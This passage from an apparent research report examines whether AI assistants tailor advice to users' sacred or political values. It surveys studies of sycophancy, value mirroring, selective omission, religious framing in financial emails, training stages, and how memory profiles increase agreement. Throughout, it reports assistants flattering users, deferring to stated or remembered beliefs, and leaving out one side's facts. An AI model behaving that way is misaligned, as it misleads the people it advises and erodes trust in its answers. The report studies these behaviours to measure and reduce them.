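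They do show how easily a company could miss a change in framing. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI researchers were working on mirroring, but their work wasn't yet part of the checks before release. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch. Those tests would catch an assistant that praises bad ideas, but probably not one that gives sound advice and tells each user that her most cherished value requires it.

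### Would a penalty on framing remove useful tailoring?

If optimization amplifies a behavior because it scores well, a company could lower the score. Shapira and colleagues look for the trained model that is as close as possible to the ordinary one but agrees with false beliefs no more often than the model did before optimization. They prove that there is exactly one, and that subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief would produce it. The penalty is

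λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. If the company applied the same penalty to duty-framed answers in the care home example, λ would be 0.5. This cancels their advantage and brings their share back to 20%. Training could still make both kinds of answer clearer or more accurate, because the penalty doesn't change how answers of the same kind compare with each other.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) had already tested something similar. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. Then they had a model comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Picking the highest-scoring of N comments made them depend more on the user's opinion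 under the ordinary reward, but less under the corrected one. Penalties have been less reliable during training. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues penalized endorsement in their empathy experiment, some runs produced models that endorsed users less, and others produced models that endorsed them more.

Framing would be harder to penalize than agreement. The agreement penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, but the daughter's belief that she owes her father care isn't false, and appealing to it may be right. If she asks what her faith teaches about aging parents, a secular answer wouldn't answer her question. A penalty on every matching frame would discourage the good uses along with the bad.

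It is also unclear how much matching the penalty should allow. For agreement with false beliefs, the rate before optimization is a sensible ceiling, since less agreement is always better. There is no similar reason to preserve the original rate of value-matched framing. If a model begins by giving nearly everyone secular advice, a rule against amplification would keep religious users from getting advice in their own moral language. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests a different target, the rate at which human advisers endorse users' actions. Applying this to framing would require choosing which advisers to copy, since the daughter's priest would mention God far more often than her father's doctor.

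Attempts to reduce sycophancy already show how a correction can remove too much:

- Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to make it less agreeable. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but the model also became 14% less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.
- *SWAY* (2026) found that simply telling Claude models not to be sycophantic made them disagree with users too much, while the same instruction made a Llama model agree more.
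- According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But when a more credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, even though half of the suggestions were correct.

An assistant that learned to disregard what users hold sacred could go wrong in the same way, although none of these interventions is a reward penalty on framing. The daughter's sense of duty is evidence of what she can live with, so good advice has to account for it.

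A narrower penalty might avoid some of this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) argues that an assistant can adapt to a user's self-image and still offer constructive guidance, and that in political discussions it should recognize the user's views but also introduce others. A company could therefore allow value-matched framing but penalize the omissions it causes. For example, it could ask the care home question on behalf of users with different values, and lower the score if only some of them are told about the night carer. That would discourage content shifts without making advice less personal. The assistant could still tell the daughter that God commands the move, as long as it also told her about the carer.

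## Do assistants already frame advice this way, and where did they learn it?

Assistants adapt to what users value, but nobody has counted how often they appeal to a user's sacred values when giving real advice. Claude often repeats values that users state, and the ones it repeats most are mainly professional, such as objectivity. In experiments, assistants that knew someone's religion or politics usually changed their moral language or their stance to match. These findings are about the fourth link, the habit in deployment. The evidence on the third link, whether preference training taught the habit, comes from studies of sycophancy. These studies suggest that models learn some deference from ordinary text, before any training as assistants, and that later training makes them give in when a user objects.

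### Values that Claude repeats

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models, rather than people, read the conversations. The models listed the values that Claude's answers expressed, openly or by implication, and the values that users explicitly stated, using short labels such as "efficiency" or "personal growth". The researchers counted a value as mirrored when the same label appeared for both Claude and the user.

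Claude mirrored users' values most often when it supported them (20.1%) and least when it strongly resisted them (1.2%), which often meant refusing a harmful request. The rate was 9.2% for mild resistance and 15.3% for what the researchers call reframing, in which Claude acknowledged the user's concern but suggested another way of looking at it. Claude therefore sometimes mirrored a user's values without simply agreeing. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people most often chose the advisor who used their own value to argue for the less expected decision, and Claude may sometimes be doing something similar when it reframes.

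Some matches would occur by chance, because Claude expresses a few values in nearly all kinds of conversation. It expressed professionalism in 22.9% of all these conversations, but in 69.1% of those where users said they valued it. For transparency, the figure rose from 17.4% to 54.8%. Chance can't explain differences that large, but the task might explain part of them, since someone who wants a professional cover letter needs a professional answer.

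The values Claude mirrored at the highest rates were professionalism, self-compassion, objectivity, patient autonomy and academic integrity. The rest of the top ten were constructive dialogue, analytical rigor, academic rigor, transparency and risk management. Patient autonomy is the closest of these to something people might refuse to trade away, and none is about faith, family duty or country. "Filial piety" and "national security" also occur among the values in Claude's answers, but three quarters of the values on the list turned up less than 0.04% of the time. The ranking is by rate, so a value could rank highly without being common, although the researchers dropped labels that came up in only one or a few conversations.

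Matching labels is also a poor way to detect religious framing. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a public chat in which a user asks an assistant to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant sets out the arguments on both sides in terms of Islamic principles and recommends asking a qualified scholar. The user's labels were "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence", while the assistant's included "religious respect" and "deference to expertise". No labels match, so the conversation would count as showing no mirroring.

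The opposite error is also possible. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the label "religious devotion" may describe the prayer without showing how Claude gives advice. The researchers raise this problem too. The 20% figure therefore shows that Claude often expresses values users have just stated, but it could overestimate or underestimate value-congruent framing.

### Newer conversations

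More recent data doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and the 20 languages people most often use with them. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The researchers wanted to know how Claude's own values vary, so they statistically removed the influence of the values users expressed. That adjustment makes sense for their purpose, but it also removes Claude's mirroring of users' values.

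A difference between languages remained. For comparable requests, Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more politeness, humor and affirmation. It expressed more rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. If the woman deciding about a care home wrote in Hindi, she might get a gentler answer than if she wrote in English, whatever she thinks about family duty. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this difference comes from the training data, or how much of it users want. The researchers also suggest that signals of age, profession or region could shift Claude's values, but they haven't tested this.

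The models also differed from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for mirroring the user's tone and formality, among other things, while Opus 4.7 stood out for questioning assumptions and warning about risks. The average differences were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they show that two assistants from one company can differ in how far they adapt to the user.

Assistants have plenty of opportunities to match values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a tension between values. Models can also make a fair guess at what a user cares about. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), a language model inferred people's values from their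 chats. Its scores correlated at about 0.58 with the people's own questionnaire answers, and about 64% were within one point of them. This supports the first link, inferring what users value, but the study covered only 20 people and measured values in general rather than sacred values.

### Financial advice with a religion attached

The most direct evidence of religious framing comes from Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. The prompts described the adviser and the client each as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, making 16 pairings. Three researchers each ran every prompt on every assistant, producing 432 emails.

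Only 12% to 18% of the emails, depending on the assistant and the decision, had no religious framing. Most of the others used openly religious language, such as "halal", "stewardship", "dharma" or quotations from scripture. The researchers also counted subtler phrases, including references to "values" and "beliefs". That may have been too generous, but these phrases accounted for only about 4% to 12% of each assistant's emails.

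These figures include 27 emails for which the prompt named no religion, and none of those contained religious framing. About nine in ten of the other 405 did. So the assistants brought religion into financial advice only when the prompt mentioned it.

When the adviser had a religion and the client had none, the assistants' advice also usually appealed to the adviser's faith, in 21 of 27 combinations of assistant, decision and religion. For example, an email from a Muslim adviser might speak of religious duty to a client who could be an atheist. This is the reverse of value-congruent framing, because the moral language fits the adviser instead of the client.

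Emails from an adviser of no stated religion to a religious client are closer to this report's question. In one, Grok wrote to a Muslim client that "Sharia-compliant investment options may bring peace of mind". This changes the content of the advice as well as its framing, since it introduces a kind of investment that other clients might not hear about. For many Muslims that would be useful. Khan and colleagues studied the language of the emails but did not test whether the substance of the recommendations changed.

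The assistants also used terms from Islamic finance more often and more easily than Hindu concepts such as Grihastha, the stage of life devoted to home and family. The researchers think this is because the training data contained more about Islamic finance. If so, an assistant that matches users' sacred values may do it better for believers whose traditions appear more often in its training data.

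The study's design limits how far these results apply to ordinary advice. A prompt that asks for an email "from a Muslim financial advisor to a Christian client" includes little else to write about, and many human writers would also assume that the religions should matter. The assistants were ghostwriting for an invented adviser, not answering a client of their own. A woman who mentions in passing that she has prayed about her father's care gives a weaker cue, and she may not want it to shape the answer. The researchers collected the emails in about May and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

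### When the model knows the user's politics

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), "identity" refers to the identity of the person the model is addressing. The researchers wrote 450 political dilemmas, each with a short factual news item containing evidence for both the left and the right. Thirteen models then gave an opinion on each item in up to 200 words.

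In some runs, the model received only the news item. In others, it also received a description of the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, a first-person statement of the user's opinion, or both. The description was in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, so it worked much like a memory profile. A panel of three language models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored every answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

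All 13 models moved toward the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had stated no opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right for right-leaning users and up to 7 points to the left for left-leaning ones. To compare models, the researchers subtracted each model's leftward movement from its rightward movement, which gives a larger number for a model that adapts more. Some of the results were:

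| Model | Response to the user's identity | Response to the user's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi leaned away from the opinion the user expressed. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi would therefore look safe on a test that only checks whether a model agrees with stated opinions, although it adapts heavily to who the user seems to be. Such a test could also miss value-congruent framing, because a user can reveal what she holds sacred without stating an opinion for the model to agree with.

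Combining an identity with an opinion shifted answers by averages of 3.8 to 7.1 points, well short of the sum of the separate shifts. In some cases, models followed the group label over the user's own words. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. The three judges agreed less about answers in this condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. For the daughter, the equivalent would be an assistant that knows she goes to church and talks about God's commands even after she has asked for purely practical advice.

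Surprisingly, six models moved less for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" than for "Committed Conservatives", by 1.2 to 4.0 points, even though the first group is the furthest to the right and has the most religious-sounding label. Fu and colleagues read the answers and found that these models became more detached and analytical. Some models may become more cautious when an identity is strongly religious or patriotic, which would reduce matching where values are most likely to be sacred.

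### Slant, omission and moral language

The scoring doesn't separate changes in stance from changes in frame. The instructions to the judges reserved the extreme scores for answers that explicitly put left-leaning or right-leaning values first, so an answer could score further right by appealing to tradition while reaching the same conclusion.

The judges also marked four kinds of bias separately. Structural bias means treating one position as the only defensible one, and selection bias means leaving out one side's facts or arguments. Framing bias covers loaded contrasts and hedging that favors one side. Normative bias means making moral judgments that go beyond the evidence in the news item.

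| What the model saw besides the news | Structural bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| The user's identity | 30% | 20% |
| The user's opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

The selection figures matter most for advice. When assistants knew only the user's political group, they left out one side's case roughly twice as often. This changes what the answer includes, as when an assistant tells only one of two daughters about the night carer.

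The framing flag detects slanted wording, whether or not the wording appeals to the user's values, so it doesn't measure value-congruent framing. It also seems less closely tied to the shifts in stance. The researchers report that when users stated an opinion, larger shifts went with structural, selection and normative bias, but they don't list framing bias. The normative flag comes closer to moral framing, but it doesn't record whose morality an answer invokes. An answer could tell a religious user that clean air protects God's creation, present both sides fairly, and receive only the normative flag or none.

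Other features of the experiment probably encouraged tailoring. The prompt included instructions to write for a user with the given background but not to mention that background. The models were also commenting on news stories, which is different from advising someone about their father. When people rated 100 of the answers that followed both an identity and an opinion, their scores agreed only moderately with the judges' (a correlation of 0.63). Still, all 13 models moved in the expected direction, so the basic finding that models adapt to an identity alone seems reliable.

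It is less clear whether a company could prevent this with a standing instruction. In *Model vs. User* (2026), language models played users who pushed a model toward one of two opposing values while the researchers tried to steer it. The steering often faded or reversed as the conversation went on, though some methods kept working. An instruction to keep advice secular, or to match it to the user, might also wear off.

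### Moral mimicry

Models could write in different groups' moral languages before chatbots became popular. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Gabriel Simmons gave language models a liberal or conservative identity, had them explain why actions were right or wrong, and counted the words associated with each moral foundation. The models' moral vocabulary shifted with the identity, broadly as moral foundations theory describes for American liberals and conservatives.

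The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT models. The OPT models were pretrained but not trained as assistants, so at least some of this ability probably comes from pretraining. That is unsurprising, because predicting text well requires predicting that a sermon and a libertarian blog will defend the same action differently.

But Simmons assigned the identity to the speaker, as did the financial email prompts that named the adviser's religion. Writing *as* a conservative requires knowing how conservatives argue, while advising a conservative in conservative terms also requires a tendency to use that knowledge on the listener. A base model might have the knowledge with or without the tendency.

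### What later training adds to deference

Researchers can investigate where a tendency comes from by comparing the same model at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao and colleagues, does this for sycophancy with 13 saved versions of models from the OLMo, Llama, Tülu, Qwen and Mistral families. The versions ranged from base models, through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, to finished assistants. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B".

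Simply counting changed answers would confuse two things, how much the suggestion influenced the model and how sure the model was beforehand. The researchers separated them by looking at the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the suggested one:

lead = ln(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts the odds enough to cancel the right answer's original lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong answer 15%, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the suggestion divides that ratio by 5, the wrong answer comes out ahead. If the finished assistant starts at 96% against 1%, dividing by 5 still leaves the right answer ahead by about 19 to 1, so the assistant looks more independent than the base model even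 though the user influenced both equally.

Finished assistants were much surer of their answers than their base models, with leads for their top answers roughly two to twenty times as large. Yet the base models already deferred to suggestions and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. There were ten such comparisons between suggestions for each model family and set of questions, and in 196 of the 200 cases the base model and the finished assistant gave more weight to the same suggestion.

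In base models, a user's opinion or a professor's statement moved the log-odds by about one unit more than merely mentioning the option did. Later training raised this difference to between two and four units in the OLMo, Qwen and Mistral models, but left it about the same in models built on Llama.

A second test gave a different result. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had started with equal confidence. Most finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers in which they had the least confidence.

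Something similar may happen in real conversations. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of the others. That doesn't prove the pushback caused the sycophancy, because people may push back more on the kinds of questions on which Claude tends to be sycophantic anyway.

Models already gave in after supervised fine-tuning, when they had only imitated example answers. In the Tülu family, models gave in most often at that stage, and preference training reduced the tendency. In the OLMo family, the tendency grew at each stage. So later training as a whole adds the behavior, but preference training can strengthen or weaken it.

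### Why earlier studies disagree

Other researchers have traced sycophancy to almost every stage of training. Yao and colleagues review these conflicting results:

- In favor of pretraining, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that preference training neither increased nor removed this. Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found an internal pattern linked to sycophancy very early in the pretraining of OLMo 3, and the finished model inherited it.
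- In favor of instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable answers, the writer nostalgebraist (2023) found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models but clear agreement in later instruction-tuned ones. Wei and colleagues (2023) found some in large base models and more after instruction tuning.
- In favor of preference training, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that models' readiness to abandon an answer under challenge grew mainly at that stage.

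According to Yao and colleagues, much of the disagreement arises because studies measured different behaviors. Perez and Wei measured how often models defer to a claim in the question, which base models already do. Several studies that identify later training as the cause measured how often models give in to an objection.

This distinction helps, but it doesn't resolve everything. Nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on different base models and got a different answer, so either the models or the procedures must differ. Genadi and colleagues (2026) also found that small base models gave up their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, while those Yao and colleagues tested mostly did not. The results may differ because base models aren't built for conversation and researchers have used different methods to make them hold one.

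### What each origin predicts for moral frames

None of these stage comparisons measured moral framing, but the same method would work for it. A researcher could ask each version of a model about the care home twice, once for a daughter who mentions praying and once for one who mentions her independence. The matching gap is how much more often the answers appeal to faith for the first daughter than for the second. The training stage at which this gap appears would depend on where the model learned to frame advice this way.

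| Main origin of the habit | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Clear gap | About the same | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Little or no gap | Gap appears | About the same |
| Preference training | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Gap appears |

Supervised fine-tuning seems the least likely source if people write the example answers, because Feinberg and Willer found that few people reframe arguments for their opponents without prompting. But a considerate writer who sees that a user is religious might well mention religion in the answer. Companies can also use answers written by other models, which would pass on those models' habits.

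More evidence points to pretraining. Simmons's results suggest that models learn the vocabulary early, and the assistants' uneven fluency in Islamic and Hindu terms seems to come more from the available text than from raters' approval. The models in the political experiment most likely learned from ordinary text that a "Committed Conservative" probably favors lower taxes. None of this shows that base models use such knowledge to suit the person they are addressing.

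Pretraining and preference training could also both be responsible. Preference training can only make more common what a model already does sometimes, so it would need some matching to start from. If both are responsible, we'd expect a small gap in the base model and a larger one after preference training. Deference to users' opinions followed roughly this pattern in the OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, though other steps in later training could be responsible for the growth. The Llama-based models show that the pattern isn't inevitable.

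If matching works like deferring to a claim in the question, an assistant should use a value when the user mentions it at the start, and so should a base model. If it works like giving in to an objection, the assistant might begin with plain practical advice and turn to family duty only after the daughter replies, "That's not how we treat parents in our family." Base models would do this much less. The comparison is limited because an assistant can change the moral frame of its advice without retracting anything, unlike a model that abandons the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

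Preference training can teach a model to express a chosen value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* paired answers that strongly expressed a value with answers that did not. It then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model, to make a small add-on for each of 19 values. The advice fitted people's value profiles best when the researchers combined these add-ons with a prompt naming the two values most relevant to the question and important to the user. But a separate step chose those values, so the add-ons only had to learn how to express them. Language models also wrote the pairs, and no user's approval was involved. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary user approval teaches a model which values to express to which users.

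Training could even have made assistants less likely to frame advice in users' sacred values. If contractors and company guidelines favor neutral, secular advice, later training may have contributed to the secular default that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found, although most of their questions gave no hint of the user's faith. A base model continuing a believer's letter might then be more likely to mention God than the finished assistant.

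## What changes when the assistant remembers the user?

Memory lets an assistant appeal to a value that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. In experiments, information about a user made most models more likely to agree with that user. It also seemed to bring the models' political explanations closer to the user's views, but only if the model had guessed those views correctly. No known experiment has measured whether memory changes the moral language of advice. Most of the evidence therefore relates only indirectly to the first link, inferring what a user values, and the fourth, the habit in deployed assistants.

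### How memory reaches the model

A language model doesn't remember anyone from one conversation to the next. The company's software keeps information about the user and places it, as ordinary text, in front of the new question. For the woman deciding about a care home, that text could be:

- saved facts, such as "Her father has dementia", which the assistant noted because she asked it to or because they seemed useful;
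- a memory profile, which might mention that she is active in her church;
- passages from old chats, which the software looks up because they seem related to her question;
- the earlier part of one very long conversation, which has much the same effect even though nothing carries over from another chat.

With memory, a church reading that the user prepared in March can affect the advice she gets in June, and she has no particular reason to expect this. An assistant without memory would have to learn of her faith from the current conversation.

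A remembered fact may not reveal whether a value is sacred. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives being vegetarian as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should remember. Some vegetarians simply dislike meat, while others wouldn't eat it for any amount of money, and the same note would describe both.

### What the main assistants remember

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved facts. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a system in which a background process goes through past chats and keeps a summary up to date, so it can pick up things users mention only in passing. OpenAI released the system first to paying users in the United States and planned to add free users over the following weeks. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may leave things out, and the sources listed under an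 answer may not include everything that shaped the answer.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off for organizations until an owner turns it on. It saves topics during a chat, including the people in a user's life. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it does not store religious beliefs, politics or similarly sensitive subjects by default. Users who opt in see a notice whenever Claude saves something sensitive. This is the clearest safeguard against value-matching from memory in any of the three assistants, but Anthropic's examples of sensitive topics don't include family duty, and paying users can have Claude search their old chats, which may still contain a conversation about faith.

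Google said when it brought the setting to Canada that Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default. In February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that free users everywhere except Europe were starting to get the feature. Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services, but only after the user connects them. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that in November Google began offering American subscribers a page where they can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers.

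Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a "tunnel vision" problem, in which Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. Gemini might also see a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user loves the genre, when the tickets were a present for a brother. An assistant could misread the daughter's church reading in the same way. The experiments by Reinero and colleagues suggest that a wrong guess about someone's values can backfire.

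Memory could also affect the third link by changing what a model can learn in training. In the experiment by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, a model learned to adapt to each user only when it could see what that user wanted, and memory profiles would make many users' values visible. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned this off. Google trains on conversations with Gemini and on the summaries and inferences that help produce Gemini's answers. If either company also trains on users' ratings of answers that draw on memory, its assistant could learn that users whose profiles mention a church like advice that mentions God.

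### Two weeks of real conversations

The most realistic study so far is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Jain and colleagues. They recruited 38 students at American colleges, of whom 17 were liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask an AI assistant. Each student had one continuous conversation with it and sent 90 messages on average.

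The researchers then tested whether these conversations made models more agreeable. They took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and reworded them so that any of the students might have asked about them. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile based on it. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

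| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with conversation (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. The profile only summarized that conversation, so extra information about the student can't explain the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect the cause was the instruction to personalize that came with the profile. They also gave the models unrelated conversations with nothing about any student, and three of the five still became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. Much of the increase therefore seems to be a general shift toward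 agreement rather than an adaptation to a particular person. An assistant that shifted this way might reassure the daughter more readily without appealing to anything she believes.

A second test measured perspective sycophancy, the closest thing to value-congruent framing known to have been measured with real users' histories. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible US government policies on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes. For each topic, students saw one explanation written with their conversation history and one without it. They used a four-point scale to rate how similar each explanation was to their own political views. This test did not include memory profiles.

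On average, the history made no detectable difference. The models also guessed students' politics, and the students rated the guesses' accuracy. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%. But explanations written with the history scored higher when the model had guessed very accurately than when it had declined to guess, by about a quarter of a point for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.4 points for Claude.

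That fits the idea that an assistant must know someone's views before it can mirror them, but the result is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not control whose politics were easy to guess. Their analysis also has no separate term for how students whose politics were easy to guess rated explanations written without their history. If those students felt closer to everything the models wrote, part of that closeness would look like an effect of the history.

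The test also mixes frame and content. A model that can choose any immigration policy might please a conservative by explaining stricter border enforcement, without changing its moral language. The students rated the overall result, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of the mirroring was a change in frame.

Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror users more after a longer period. They could not test the companies' own memory features, which are available only in the finished products, so they built profiles with a simple method. ChatGPT's summary or Claude's list of topics could have a larger or smaller effect.

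### A profile directly before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues invented their users, so they could change one part of the background at a time. They gave 14 models the messages from SycoDrift, their test set of attempts to make an assistant agree with something doubtful. Before each message, the model received a one-paragraph profile, a 32,000-token conversation (roughly 24,000 words), both, or neither. The table shows how much each kind of background changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

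| Background before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then long text on science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| Long text on science, mathematics and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

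All 14 models became more sycophantic when the user's own profile came directly before the message, though the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was weaker when a long text came between the profile and the message. If commercial assistants behave similarly, a profile may have the most influence at the start of a new chat, when little text separates it from the user's message.

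Another user's profile made little difference, so the match between profile and user mattered here. In the students' case, knowing more about the user didn't seem to be what made models agreeable. The results may differ because the two tests used different kinds of questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for a particular invented person, so the right profile could make a doubtful claim look more credible. If a profile described the daughter as a former nurse, for example, a model might accept her mistaken claim about dementia. The Reddit conflicts had nothing to do with the individual students, so their profiles could do little to make a claim more credible.

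Agreement also rose when a personal conversation came from a different invented user, but fell slightly with neutral technical text. The students' study found a similar general shift toward agreement, although in some models even impersonal conversations caused it. Talking about someone's life may make a model more accommodating, whoever the person is.

Even without added background, models gave in more often when users seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than when they seemed most open to it (14.0%). Someone defending a sacred value may well seem closed to disagreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this part of their work a stress test, because real memories are often sparser and messier than a paragraph written to fit the person.

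### Remembered beliefs and identities

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions together with 4 to 16 remembered facts about an invented user. In 200 cases, the memories included a belief or part of the user's identity, but the question called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the belief or identity in about 98% of these cases. Models deferred most often, 94.9% of the time on average, when the question invited them to affirm how users saw themselves, compared with 92.4% when the memory was a stated belief.

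These figures greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see such a failure. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers went wrong. The gap between identity and belief is also too small to mean much when nearly everything fails. The comparison between models is more useful. GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the cases, while Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Qwen3 failed all of them. GPT-5.1 had also been the steadiest model with the students' profiles. So the problem isn't inevitable, though the results for Gemini 3 Pro show that newer models don't necessarily avoid it.

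Another 200 cases tested whether memories from one part of a user's life would intrude on an unrelated question, and the median model failed 53% of them. In one common pattern, a broad idea seemed to connect two separate subjects, as sacrifice could connect the daughter's church reading with her question about care homes. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between cases, these failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. This suggests that models use a memory when its theme relates in some way to the question, and faith or family duty can relate to almost any personal decision.

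In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly. They built user profiles from long simulated friendships between 20 speakers, then wrote 100 questions that made exaggerated claims based on the speakers' values and invited the assistant to agree. Scores ranged from 0, if the model gave in completely, to 100, if it resisted completely. Each model answered once without memory and once with each of four memory systems.

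| Model | Without memory | With memory (range across four systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 49.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 | 55.4–60.6 |

The questions were loaded, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about everyday advice. But the models answered the same questions with and without memory, and every model scored much lower with it. Scores on the whole benchmark, which also covers irrelevant and repetitive personalization, fell by 26.2% to 61.1%. The more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than simple retrieval of past text.

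Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the memory systems retrieved old information even when it was irrelevant to the question. When answering, the models gave the remembered text more than twice as much weight per token as the question. Memory also made answers to different questions more alike. If the same happens with moral language, an assistant that remembers the daughter's faith might bring it up when she asks about the home's fees, her brother and her job.

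None of these scores measures framing, because a model could use the daughter's faith to support her first inclination or to argue against it.

### Limiting which memories the assistant uses

One possible remedy is to give the assistant only the memories relevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this with software that measures how similar in meaning each memory is to the question. As they raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, unwanted intrusions fell from 50% to zero and deference to remembered beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest setting removed nearly all the benefit of having a memory.

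They also had a language model choose which memories to pass on. This kept most of the useful ones and reduced intrusions from 50% to 31%, but it hardly changed deference to remembered beliefs. This makes sense because a belief about the subject of a question is relevant to it. The same difficulty would arise with sacred values. If the daughter asks whether to move her father, a good filter should drop her taste in music and keep her belief that children owe their parents care. A thoughtful adviser would want to know about that belief, and an assistant would need it to match her values.

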